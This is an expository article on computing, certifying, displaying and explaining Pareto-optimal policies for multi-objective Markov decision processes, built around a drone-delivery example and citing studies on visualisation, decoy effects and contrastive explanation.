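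How much flight time the drone company adds by choosing a fixed policy over a mixture depends on its limit. At 1.5%, a fixed policy adds 7 minutes per flight. At 1.6%, it adds 2.4 minutes, because E now complies and takes 34 minutes, while the best mixture, B on 60% of flights and C on the rest, takes 31.6. At 2%, it adds no time, because B is at a corner. A chooser who wants a fixed policy should therefore see E on the list, but software that searches only with weights will never include it.

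Ruling out randomised policies also makes the computation harder. The achievability problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of objectives is fixed and policies may be randomised. Delgrange and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for policies that use neither randomness nor memory, even with two objectives, so no known algorithm is fast on every model. Their proof uses a model that moves at random to one of many states, where the policy picks one of two destinations. To reach each destination with probability exactly 1/2, a deterministic policy must split the states into two groups of equal total probability. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. A randomised policy can avoid this problem by tossing a fair coin in every state.

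Their algorithm gives each action in each state a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to a commercial optimiser, which searches one region of possible results after another. The algorithm approximated the fronts of several models with more than 100,000 states. But a model's size was a poor guide to its difficulty, since a scheduling problem with 117 states and three objectives took 34 minutes.

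Removing a policy's memory can limit what it achieves more than removing its random choices. In one of Delgrange and colleagues' examples, a policy with neither can reach two goals with probability 0.7 each, or reach one for certain and the other never. A policy that makes no random choices but remembers whether it has visited a particular state reaches one goal for certain and the other with probability 0.8. Policies can also use memory to imitate random choices, for example by counting steps until a rare event becomes likely enough, though the amount of memory needed can grow without limit. An engineer who wants predictable behaviour might therefore allow a little memory before allowing random choices.

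### What makes an option verified

Calling B a verified Pareto-optimal policy means that B takes 26 minutes and loses 2% of drones in the model, and that no policy in the model does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Some methods prove both claims, and others support only the first.

Solving a linear program in exact arithmetic proves both. Value iteration normally uses rounded numbers and stops when the scores have nearly stopped changing, but this doesn't guarantee that the remaining error is small. If each round closes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining error, a change of one millionth can leave an error of 0.01, as large as C's probability of loss. Forejt and colleagues found that stricter thresholds led to very similar results on their models, but this may not hold for other models. D'Argenio and colleagues warn that existing tools give inconsistent answers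 on some models in which a policy can loop forever.

Delgrange and colleagues' experiments show that one of the two claims can be established without the other. Their optimiser sometimes makes rounding errors, so they recalculated the values of every policy it found in exact arithmetic. This confirmed what each policy achieves but could not show that the optimiser had found the best one, so they acknowledge that the front may be inaccurate.

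Researchers have also found bugs in probabilistic model checkers. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) addresses this by having the software produce a certificate along with its answer. The certificate is a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check, so the user doesn't have to trust the program that produced it.

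If a target is achievable, the certificate is a list of expected visits, like *x*, *w* and *z* for the windy roof. A checker substitutes them into the equations and confirms that they give 30 minutes and 3%. Given only the policy, the checker would first have to calculate its probabilities, which takes more work and more complicated software.

If the answer is that a target is impossible, the certificate consists of weights and a score for each state. Take a rate of 500 minutes per loss, and give the windy roof a score of 45 and calm air a score of 25:

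- crossing in wind costs 20 + 500 × 0.05 = 45
- waiting costs 10 + 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 25 = 45
- crossing in calm air costs 20 + 500 × 0.01 = 25

No action costs less than the score of the state where the drone takes it, so no policy can score below 45 from the start. A target of 30 minutes and 2% losses would score 40, which makes it impossible in this small model. Three lines of arithmetic have excluded every policy, including those with memory and random choices. (B beats this bound in the company's own model because that model has more routes.)

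Baier and colleagues note that the 2012 method does not produce an easily checkable certificate when a target is achievable. It computes suitable weights, but not the other numbers that a checker needs. A certifying program may have to solve two linear programs instead of one, which took modest extra time in their experiments. On models with up to about 15,000 states, finding a certificate took less than two seconds on average for every type of query, and building the model took longer. Storm's ordinary, uncertified check usually took less than a tenth of a second.

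A certificate can also help people understand a result, because it may identify a small part of the model that is enough to prove it. For one network protocol, less than 1% of the states were enough to show that a target was achievable. Proofs about all policies sometimes needed the entire model. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) later extended the certificates to requirements on unending behaviour, such as answering every request eventually.

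Certificates are available only where an exact algorithm exists. For other combinations of objectives, Gerasimou, Cámara and colleagues (2021) use an evolutionary search in *Evolutionary-Guided Synthesis of Verified Pareto-Optimal MDP Policies*. The search varies and recombines candidate policies, a model checker computes what each one achieves, and the better candidates survive into the next generation. Each policy's values are therefore verified, but "Pareto-optimal" means only that the search found nothing better, because evolutionary methods cannot establish in finite time an upper bound on what is achievable, as D'Argenio and colleagues observe.

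The sampling method of D'Argenio and colleagues also weakens the first claim, in exchange for speed. It represents each policy by a 32-bit number. Whenever the simulated system reaches a state, the program feeds this number and the state into a hash function, whose output selects an action. The same number always selects the same action in the same state, so the program can simulate a complete policy without storing it, and its memory use does not grow with the model. It simulates thousands of randomly chosen policies, discards those that look poor, and then runs fresh simulations of the survivors so that lucky early results do not inflate their final figures.

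All the results on the sampled front are achievable with a chosen level of confidence, which was 90% in the experiments. But the best policies may be missing, and D'Argenio and colleagues explain that the probability of this cannot be determined by a method that treats the model as a black box. On models whose true fronts they knew, they measured the shortfall as the factor by which every sampled result would have to improve for the sampled front to cover the true one. The factor was between 1.01 and 1.07 on a small model about picking fruit from a tree, between about 7 and 20 on energy-aware scheduling, and between 43 and 117 on the largest version of a puzzle about carrying breakable bottles. However, sampling took only between 10 seconds and about 8 minutes to produce a front for the six-objective model that Storm failed to finish.

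For the drone company, a missing policy could be worse than an imprecise number. Suppose sampling finds A and C but never tries B. The only choice in the table is then between A and C, where C takes 500 more minutes for each drone loss it avoids. A manager who values a drone at 300 minutes picks A, and one who values it at 600 picks C. The figures for A and C are accurate, but both managers would prefer B.

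### A model that includes the operator

All these guarantees concern the model, which may include a person. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting with Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a surveillance drone and its human operator, including the operator's workload and fatigue. A policy for such a model can take the operator's condition into account. For example, if tired operators are more likely to make mistakes, the drone might take a longer route that gives them less work late in a shift.

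When the model includes a human operator, the front depends on the operator as well as the machine. A policy that is safe with a rested operator may be dominated when the operator is tired. A certificate would confirm the calculation under either assumption, so the company would need evidence about its own staff to know which front applies. The person choosing the policy might also be the operator being modeled, and have reason to dispute the model's assumptions about fatigue.

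Delgrange and colleagues used this drone as one of their test cases, with two objectives and policies that use neither randomness nor memory. For a version with about 200,000 states, their software took under 7 minutes to approximate the front to within 1% of each objective's range, and it returned 39 points. At ten times the precision, it took more than an hour and a half and returned 332 points, far more than an operator could compare one by one.

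## Displaying the options

An operator cannot use a list of 332 policies without a display, and its designer must decide how many policies to show, which ones, on what kind of chart and with what scales. Cibulski (2024) argues in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* that people form their preferences step by step while choosing. If so, these decisions matter more than they would if people arrived with settled preferences and only had to look up the policy that fits them. A dispatcher who has never considered how many minutes a drone is worth may work out an answer while looking at a chart, and that answer might depend on the chart.

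### How many policies to show, and which

Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems*, compared three displays of Pareto-efficient options in the laboratory. Their starting point was the heavy mental burden that a long list of such options puts on the chooser. Lee, in *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, summarises earlier work in which people chose more slowly and more randomly when they had more options. But people can't choose a policy that the display leaves out, so whoever shortens the list makes part of the choice.

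The simplest way to shorten the list of options is to compute the Pareto front less precisely. Delgrange and colleagues did this and got 39 policies instead of 332. This removes near-duplicates, but 39 may still be too many.

Another way is to keep the extremes and a compromise. *Dynamic Pareto Optimization of Consolidated Bioprocessing* keeps seven policies for a process that makes ethanol. Six are each the best on one objective and show the limits of what the process can do, and the seventh is a "balanced-knee" compromise.

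A knee is a point on the front where a small gain on one objective starts to require a large sacrifice on another. B is the knee of the drone's front, because the sacrifice needed to avert a loss rises sevenfold there. The ethanol paper uses a definition that works with any number of objectives. It defines the knee as the real policy closest to an ideal policy that has the best value on every objective, with all objectives put on a common scale. If 0 is the best value on the drone's front and 1 is the worst, A is at (0, 1), B at (0.3, 0.25) and C at (1, 0). Their distances from the ideal at (0, 0) are 1, 0.39 and 1, so B is also the knee by this definition.

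The result depends on which other policies are on the front. Suppose a revised model also allows policy F, which waits for near-perfect weather, takes 120 minutes and loses 0.9% of drones. Hardly anyone would want F, but it stretches the time scale so far that C's 40 minutes now count as short. B's distance from the ideal changes to 0.27 and C's to 0.20, so C becomes the "balanced" policy even though A, B and C are the same as before.

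A knee such as B has the advantage that people who disagree widely about the worth of a drone can still agree on it. But a manager who values a drone at 2,000 minutes should choose C, and labeling B "balanced" gives that manager no reason to reconsider.

The software can also show one policy at a time. *Interactive Multiobjective Procedure for Mixed Problems and Its Application to Capacity Planning* next proposes the policy that gains most on the objective the chooser wants to improve, per unit lost on the other. A dispatcher who starts at A and asks for fewer losses would see B next, because B cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points per extra minute, compared with 0.24 for E and 0.2 for C. The proposal after B is C, so the dispatcher never sees E, although E is the fastest fixed policy that keeps losses to 1.6%.

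### Four charts of the same three policies

To compare four common charts, suppose the company also wants to save battery charge. The numbers in brackets run from 0 for the best of the three policies to 1 for the worst.

| Policy | Time (minutes) | Probability of loss | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (0) | 0.050 (1) | 40% (0) |
| B | 26 (0.3) | 0.020 (0.25) | 45% (0.2) |
| C | 40 (1) | 0.010 (0) | 65% (1) |

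A scatter plot shows each policy as a dot, with time on one axis and loss on the other. The line from A to B falls steeply and the line from B to C is much flatter, so the chooser can see the exchange rate change without calculating it. Showing the battery as well requires another visual cue, such as dot size, or more plots. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (Gao, Nie and Li, 2019) points out that plotting every pair of *m* objectives takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 plots, which is three for the drone but 15 for six objectives.

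A parallel coordinates plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across all of them. If the axes are in the order time, loss, battery, the line for A goes from low to high to low, the line for C does the opposite, and the two cross twice. Crossing lines between neighbouring axes indicate a trade-off. If the designer puts battery next to time, A and C cross only once, although the policies are the same. Gao and colleagues describe a method that puts the objectives that conflict most next to each other, so that the trade-offs are easy to see. With hundreds of policies, the lines cover one another.

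A heat map is a table with colours in place of numbers. If darker cells mean worse results, A's row is light, dark, light and C's is dark, light, dark, while B's is fairly light throughout. The colours make a policy with one serious weakness easy to spot, but amounts are harder to judge. B loses twice as many drones as C, yet their cells for loss would look much alike.

A radar chart arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel and joins each policy's values into a shape. This encourages people to compare areas, which can badly mislead them. If the best values are at the hub, A shrinks to a single line because it is best on two objectives and worst on the third, while C forms a large triangle. A then seems to have almost no flaws, although it loses one drone in twenty. If the best values are at the rim instead, A forms the large triangle and C becomes the line.

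Gao and colleagues compared six kinds of chart on standard test problems with 3 to 15 objectives and concluded that none of them alone shows a Pareto front completely. They judged the charts by inspecting them and did not test users. Some of the charts reduce many objectives to two dimensions and place similar policies close together. The positions have no physical meaning, so a dispatcher could see that two policies differ but not which one is safer.

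The scale on any of these charts affects how large the differences between policies look. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 5%, the gap in loss between B and C is a third of the gap between A and B. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is about three quarters. If the designer plots safe flights on an axis from 0 to 100%, the three policies look nearly level, at 95%, 98% and 99%. All three charts are accurate, but the first is the best choice for a company that pays for each drone, because equal distances on it stand for equal numbers of lost drones.

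### Experiments with a correct answer

To compare displays, researchers need a way to score people's answers. Some questions have a correct answer, such as which policy loses fewer drones or whether B dominates D. The choice between B and C has no correct answer, so a display that helps people answer the factual questions may not help them choose.

In an experiment reported in *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation (2022)*, people compared the distances between points. Scatter plots worked well with two dimensions, but people did significantly better with parallel coordinates as the number of dimensions rose to as many as eight. They also looked more at the left side of scatter plots and at the centre of parallel coordinates. If a scatter plot has time on the horizontal axis, the fastest and riskiest policies are on the left. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective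 Decision Aids* tested how well people understood trade-offs and found parallel coordinates more effective than a plain table.

*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared parallel coordinates, heat maps, radar charts and sets of scatter plots, varying the number of options and dimensions. Participants made decisions on behalf of someone else, as Dy explains in *Improving Design Decisions through Data Visualisations*, and the researchers scored how close their choices came to the optimal option. Participants decided faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. The results suggest that people consider only a limited number of dimensions, however many the chart contains. People who often used charts did better, so training may help.

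*The Effectiveness of Interactive Visualizations for Multi-Attribute Decision Making with Contextual Data* (Kim, 2018) tested SimulSort, a table that sorts every column at once so that a user can see how an option ranks on each attribute. An ordinary spreadsheet sorts whole rows by one column at a time. The 127 participants chose an apartment, a laptop and a printer, each from 30 options with seven attributes, and only three options in each list were undominated. The odds of picking one of those three were 2.5 times as high with SimulSort (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.8). SimulSort users took longer, 137 seconds on average against 87.

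There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, Kim excluded 93 of the 220 people recruited because they did not share the assumed preferences, such as preferring a shorter trip to work. Dominance depends on people agreeing about which direction is better for every objective, and many did not. Second, in the published list, one of the three supposedly undominated apartments is the same as another apartment except that the other is two minutes closer. This is probably a misprint, but if participants saw the same list, the scoring was wrong for that apartment.

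The larger problem for a company that has already removed dominated policies is the measure, because every option on a Pareto front is undominated and everyone would get full marks. SimulSort might help an analyst check a raw list for policies like D, but the experiment gives no evidence that it helps anyone choose between A, B and C.

In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems* (Oprean, Spence and colleagues, 2019), 142 participants used sliders to set how much waste a factory discharges into a lake. They made nine decisions with up to three objectives: economic benefit, water quality and reliability, meaning a low chance of passing an ecological tipping point. Some saw the trade-off diagram change as they moved the sliders, while others saw six fixed examples. The study used a different score, the share of randomly generated plans that lay farther from the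 Pareto front than the participant's plan.

With two objectives and two sliders, the interactive group, who could experiment freely, scored 0.74, and the group shown fixed examples scored 0.55. With three objectives and two sliders, the interactive group scored 0.43, slightly worse than random plans would, and the other group scored 0.57. Oprean and colleagues suggest that the fixed examples forced people to think about how the system worked, or gave them a good plan to copy.

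They also tested a version that replaced the lake, the factory and the objectives with letters. People who saw the real labels answered 59% of questions about the system correctly, compared with 28% for those who saw letters. But the group with real labels scored lower on two of the single-objective decisions, 0.78 against 0.92 and 0.82 against 0.93. The paper recommends adding such context to improve decisions, but its own scores do not support that. Understanding the system and finding its best settings were different skills here, and an operator who has a finished list of policies mainly needs to understand the system.

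In the two-objective decisions, the interactive display also led people to favour water quality more often than the other group did, and to make choices that were more alike. Distance from the front does not indicate whether these choices were better. The interactive users may have found the point at which the lake deteriorates, which would be a good reason to protect it. The other group may have copied the examples, which covered a wide range of preferences. If so, whoever picked the examples influenced the result.

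Other experiments left the choice open. In *An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection*, people who used parallel coordinates found the task easier and felt less conflict than people who used heat maps, though the time they took did not differ significantly. Feeling less conflict is weak evidence of a good choice. *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* used a better measure, checking whether the holiday package each participant chose fitted the preferences they had reported. Parallel coordinates, sets of scatter plots and tables were comparable on most measures.

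None of this gives a company a strong reason to prefer one chart over another for choices of value. For two objectives, a scatter plot beside a table of the exact figures is a sensible default.

### The attraction effect

Even when there is no correct choice, researchers can test whether something irrelevant changes what people choose. The best-studied example is the attraction effect, in which adding a dominated option makes the option that dominates it more popular. Researchers call the dominated option the decoy, the option that dominates it the target, and the remaining option the competitor.

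D is a decoy for B, because B dominates it and neither A nor C does. If the company leaves D in the table, more dispatchers may choose B. One explanation is that B becomes easier to justify, because a dispatcher can point out that it beats D on both objectives, although that is no reason to choose B over A or C. Another explanation is that the decoy changes how much weight people give to each objective.

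Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, tested whether the attraction effect occurs with charts. In their first experiment, 305 people chose a gym by its cleanliness and the variety of its machines, using a table or a scatter plot. Some saw two gyms, and others also saw a third, the decoy, which was slightly worse than one of the two, the target. In the table, the decoy raised the target's share by 20 percentage points when the target had more variety, but lowered it by 6 points when the target was cleaner. On the scatter plot, the share rose by 3 and 18 points respectively. With only about 50 people in each group, these separate figures are unreliable, but the combined results favoured an attraction effect on both displays.

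In their second experiment, 73 people each made 20 choices among lottery tickets shown on scatter plots, with real money at stake. Each plot had two undominated tickets, one with a higher chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, both worth about $10 on average. The researchers placed 10 to 20 decoys near one ticket and, in a matching task, near the other. People chose the ticket with the higher chance of winning 15 percentage points more often when the decoys were near it (95% confidence interval 10 to 22).

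The 15 points overstate the effect on people in general. The researchers excluded the 27% of submissions in which the person chose the better chance every time, because such strong preferences leave no room for an effect. Counting those people as zero lowers the average to about 10 points. An earlier experiment with scatter plots was inconclusive. Still, a dispatcher without firm views about how much a drone is worth resembles the people who remained in the sample.

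In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue that the attraction effect may occur only when numbers describe every feature of the options. In one of their tests, a decoy nearly doubled the target's share when bets appeared in a table of numbers, but had no effect when pie charts showed the chances of winning. If they are right, the effect may matter little for many everyday purchases but could still occur when people choose from a table of verified policies, which consists entirely of numbers.

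Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects*, looked for a chart that prevents the effect. About 468 people chose magazine subscriptions, streaming services, coffee gift cards and phone plans from one of five displays. Overall, the decoy raised the target's share from 53.8% to 64.8%. The increase was statistically significant for tables, scatter plots and parallel coordinates, but not for two kinds of bar chart.

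This is weaker support for bar charts than it appears. The researchers tested each display separately, with about 90 people per display, and did not test whether the displays differed. One of the bar charts showed a similar tendency that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.077). Jeong and colleagues think bars helped people compare unit prices. A drone policy has no unit price, so bars might not help a dispatcher in the same way.

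*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) tested two remedies with the same lottery tickets. In the first test, with 207 people, an orange outline marked the undominated tickets. The attraction effect was 5 percentage points with the outline and 11 without it, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −1 to 12, so the outline may not have helped. In the second test, 203 people had to delete unwanted tickets until one was left. This cut the effect from 8 points to 1.3, with a confidence interval of 2 to 11 points for the difference.

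It is unclear why deletion worked. The researchers expected people to delete the decoys and then compare the two good tickets, but in 65% of trials people deleted one of the good tickets while some decoys were still on the screen. The task also took 14 minutes instead of six and a half, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down.

### Decoys and middle options on a Pareto front

Software that computes a Pareto front has already removed D, so the usual attraction effect should not arise, but the display can create new decoys. If the table rounds losses to whole percentages, E's 1.6% and B's 2.0% both appear as 2%, and B, which is faster, appears to dominate E.

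Leaving an objective off a chart can also make a Pareto-optimal policy look dominated. With noise as a third objective, D is on the front, but on a scatter plot of time against losses it is worse than B on both axes. A dispatcher may therefore reject D in favour of B because the plot doesn't show that D is quieter. A designer who plots only two of the three objectives should mark the policies that are on the front because of the third.

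Hiding every dominated policy also has a drawback. The 2017 paper by Dimara and colleagues warns that the software may not include all of a person's criteria, and recommends that users, not the software, turn on such filters. For the drone company, this could mean a button that reveals D to a dispatcher concerned about noise.

The compromise effect, people's tendency to choose middle options over extreme ones, is a bigger concern for fronts because it can occur when every option is undominated. Dimara and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that highlighting the front does not help, because all the options would be highlighted. Whoever decides where the list starts and stops also decides which policy looks moderate. B is in the middle of a list of A, B and C, but if the list is B, C and F, the middle option is C.

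The decoy experiments do not measure how strong this effect is. In the lottery tests, the researchers kept only two undominated tickets so that a preference for the middle could not interfere. A front usually has more than two policies, so this preference is the risk that matters most for the drone company.

### Testing a display before use

A company can run its own test with its dispatchers. The test should use invented routes, so that no answer affects a real flight, and proceed roughly as follows.

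1. Ask questions that have correct answers, such as which policy is fastest and how many drones B would lose in 1,000 flights. If dispatchers get these wrong, fix the chart before studying their choices.
2. Reorder the display. Swap the axes of the scatter plot, or the rows and columns of the table, and assign the versions at random, as Dimara and colleagues did with the gyms.
3. Rescale it. Start the axis at zero in one version and at the lowest value in another, and show lost drones in one version and safe flights in another.
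4. Change the set. A dispatcher who picks B from A, B and C should still pick B from B, C and F, because B and C are available both times. Restoring D should not make B more popular either, unless D's presence tells the dispatcher something new.
5. Compare each choice with a preference that the dispatcher stated separately, for instance the largest delay worth accepting to save one drone.

If dispatchers recognise two versions of the same route, they may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. In the lottery experiment, the researchers kept matching tasks at least five pages apart and mixed in seven unrelated ones.

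If each person made only one choice, the company would need about 175 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 15 percentage points. Few companies have that many dispatchers, so each dispatcher should see both versions of many routes.

The company should decide in advance how large a shift in dispatchers' choices it will accept. If dispatchers switch from B to C whenever F is added to the list, their choices are weak evidence of what a drone is worth, and a manager could reasonably set the exchange rate instead.

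## Explaining how the policies differ in behaviour

A dispatcher can understand every figure in the table and still not know what the drone will do. Suppose A and C both fly over the rooftops, but A crosses the windy roof at once and C waits for calm air. B flies low between the buildings, out of the wind. Their times and losses don't show these differences, and another policy that follows a motorway could have exactly the same figures as B.

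*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a submarine has to find valuable treasure quickly, with treasures on both sides of its starting point. Two neighbouring policies on the Pareto front have almost the same scores, but one sends the submarine left and the other right. If the water on the left were hostile territory, that difference could matter more than either score.

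For larger problems, the method searches for neighbouring policies on the Pareto front that have similar scores but behave very differently. It runs each policy 50 times, compresses every run into three numbers with a neural network, and averages the results to compare behaviour. Among 160 policies for a simulated one-legged robot, this search flagged a pair in which one policy lunges forward with large movements and the other stays upright and moves smoothly.

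On that robot and on a simulated two-legged runner, policies with similar scores usually behaved alike. The differences in the runner's flagged pair were hard to see on video. These policies were learned and had not been verified, but proving their scores would not have shown how the robot moves.

### Why this plan and not that one

A contrastive explanation compares the selected plan with one the software could have selected instead. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) generate such explanations for a robot that drives through a building. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep away from private offices, and a weighted sum of these three objectives determines its plan.

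Once it has the plan, the software takes each objective in turn and looks for policies that improve it by some minimum amount. Among those policies, it picks the one that does best on the remaining objectives, using the original weights. The calculation is a program over expected visits, like the one for the windy roof. It adds yes-or-no variables to rule out random choices, because fixed policies are easier to describe. If no policy can improve an objective, the user learns that the plan already has the best possible value for that objective.

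The software then fills in a text template. In an example from Garlan (2021), *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, the robot's chosen path takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions and is somewhat intrusive. A more direct path would take 4 minutes but have 0.4 expected collisions and be very intrusive. According to the generated text, the robot rejected the direct path because the time saved is "not worth" the extra collisions and intrusion.

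That last statement needs an exchange rate. If the company has set *r* at 600 minutes per loss, the software can correctly report that C's extra safety is worth 6 minutes per flight but takes 14. If nobody has set a rate, the model contains no basis for calling the extra safety "not worth" the time, and the template would present a value judgement as a calculated result.

The minimum improvement also affects what the user learns. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small one can produce alternatives too similar to the plan to show the trade-off. Suppose the software is explaining B and looks for an alternative that cuts the probability of loss by at least 0.3 percentage points. It finds E, which adds 2,000 minutes per loss averted. If the minimum is 0.5 points, it finds C, which adds 1,400 minutes per loss averted. A manager who would accept up to 1,600 extra minutes to avoid losing a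 drone should choose C, but would keep B after seeing only the comparison with E.

### Testing the explanations on people

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online, 99 of whom gave valid answers. Each person received one of 16 cost profiles, which put a price on every objective (for example, $1 per second of travel). The person then judged, in three scenarios, whether the robot's plan was the best available for that profile. The plan was the best in half of the 48 scenarios, and in the other half the robot had planned with weights that differed from the profile's. Everyone saw the plan on a map together with its values on the three objectives. About half of the participants also saw a contrastive explanation with one to three alternatives.

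The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). In the fitted model, a typical participant's chance of being right rose from about 68% to 89% when the plan suited the profile, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not. Without an explanation, people were worse than chance at recognising an unsuitable plan, and Garlan reports that they tended to agree with the robot.

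Explanations also raised participants' confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants made more mistakes with unsuitable plans than with suitable ones but were about equally confident with both, so their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had noticed a problem.

The benefit would probably be smaller for a dispatcher choosing from a table. The comparison group saw only one plan, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing alternatives, which a dispatcher with A, B and C on the screen already has. The dispatcher also has to decide what a drone is worth, whereas the participants knew the price of a collision and had passed a test on applying such prices, so they had only to compare costs.

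### Showing where two policies disagree

Some explanations show behaviour directly. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) lets one policy control a simulation and checks at each step what another would do. When the two differ, the program records the next few steps under each policy, then continues the simulation under the first. The user sees the most important disagreements as short video clips. In one experiment, the clips helped people identify the better of two agents more reliably than separate summaries of each agent. In a second experiment, which tested whether people could recognise differences in behaviour, the clips did no worse than the summaries.

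Neither of two policies on a Pareto front is better overall, so this method could miss how they differ. It ranks a disagreement highly when both policies' own estimates agree that one of them ended up in a better position. If A's estimates favour crossing the windy roof and C's favour waiting, the two may largely cancel out, and the method could rank this disagreement low even though it is the only difference between A and C.

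*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that aims to separate differences in preference from differences in ability. When two policies choose different actions, the method keeps the disagreement only if both strongly favour their own action, rate the starting position about equally, and give similar ratings to the positions they each reach. It then describes how those positions differ, for instance in speed. The test case was a car merging into a lane, either safely behind another car or more quickly in front of it.

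With an exact model, two policies can differ in a single decision. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that neighbouring fixed policies on the boundary of the achievable set differ in only one state-action pair. For B and C, this would be the decision at the depot whether to fly between the buildings or over the rooftops. An explanation could begin with that decision, although it changes the rest of the trip.

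### Grouping policies by scores and behaviour

Comparing policies in pairs is impractical when there are hundreds. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore sort them into groups. They run each policy 50 times and represent its behaviour by the five states in which the choice of action most affects the expected result. A search algorithm then looks for groups whose members are similar both in their scores and in these states. Because these two aims can conflict, the search produces a Pareto front of groupings, and someone has to choose one before anyone chooses a policy.

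Osika and colleagues examined 12 policies for a car on a simulated highway. Grouping the policies by score and grouping them by behaviour gave almost unrelated results. Three fast policies had similar scores, but video clips showed that two of them overtook freely while the third kept far behind the car in front. Across four test problems, the method was clearly better than a standard clustering method on one, slightly better on two and slightly worse on one. This comparison measured the quality of the groups, not their usefulness to people. No users took part, and Osika and colleagues call user studies "a critical next step".

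The five states also don't show what a policy does in them. The windy roof would probably be a critical state for both A and C, so the software could treat the two policies as similar even though one crosses and the other waits. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical users only a representative policy from each group, so this mistake could remove A or C from the list.

### Tracing a trade-off to particular movements

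Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, investigate which parts of a policy's behaviour produce its trade-off. Their method has five steps.

1. Run the policy 25 times with a fixed preference, such as equal weights on speed and energy saving.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 time steps and encode each segment as numbers.
3. Group similar segments.
4. Train a new policy to imitate all the recordings, and then train another for each group, with that group's segments left out.
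5. Compare the scores. If leaving out a group raises one objective and lowers the other, that behaviour helped to set the trade-off.

They tested the method on three simulated robots, without human participants. For a two-legged runner with equal weights, leaving out the short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Leaving out a group of long, fast strides lowered speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. (One passage in the paper reverses the first result, but the table and the videos agree with each other.)

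The explanation describes the imitation, which may differ from the original policy. For a simulated swimmer with equal weights, the original scored 130 on the first objective and the imitation scored 100 before the researchers left anything out. For two of the three groups, leaving the group out changed the score by about 26 points, which is less than the 30-point gap between the original and the imitation.

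The drone company does not need an imitation, because it can calculate the same breakdown from the expected visits in its model. Waiting accounts for 20 of C's 40 minutes, and the calm crossing accounts for all of its 1% risk.

### An explanation of B against C

The company could use these figures to write an explanation for its dispatchers:

B flies low between the buildings and takes 26 minutes on average. C flies over the rooftops and waits at one of them until the wind drops. It takes 40 minutes on average, including 20 minutes of waiting, and a quarter of its trips take 50 minutes or more. Over 1,000 flights, B loses about 20 drones and C about 10. Choosing B over C therefore saves an average of 14 minutes per flight but loses about one more drone per 100 flights, or one for every 1,400 minutes saved. These figures do not account for noise or privacy.

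The explanation doesn't recommend either policy, since the company may not have set a rate. It includes the long waits because the average doesn't show them. If the parcel is blood that spoils after 40 minutes, C delivers it too late on at least a quarter of trips, and the dispatcher can rule C out without deciding what a drone is worth.

### Whether explanation improves the choice

An explanation like this could expose an error in the model. C's figures assume that the wind drops during half of the ten-minute waits. A dispatcher who knows that the roof is windy all afternoon would realise from the explanation that the drone might wait there for hours, but would have no reason to suspect this from "40 minutes, 1%" alone.

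Explaining how the policies differ could also reveal a harm that the objectives omit, such as B's flights past people's bedroom windows. Mone and colleagues give an imagined example with the submarine, in which someone inspects two policies with similar scores, notices that one enters forbidden water, and revises the objectives. Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people would notice such omissions, because it gave participants a correct model and a price for every objective that counted.

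Explanations that mention only Pareto-optimal alternatives may hide such an omission. B dominates D on time and losses, so the software would never offer D as a contrast. Garlan describes an extension that lets users ask why the robot did not do something specific, which the software handles by adding the requested behaviour as a constraint and planning again. If a dispatcher asked why the drone doesn't follow the river, the software would produce D, which takes 4 minutes longer than B and loses 10 more drones per 1,000 flights. The dispatcher could then point out that D passes over 10 homes instead of 400.

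Other experiments measure understanding. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports one. With the new explanations, participants correctly answered more questions about what a group of agents would do, and they also rated those explanations more highly. Predicting behaviour is useful to a dispatcher, but someone who can predict exactly what B and C will do may still choose the one that fits their priorities less well.

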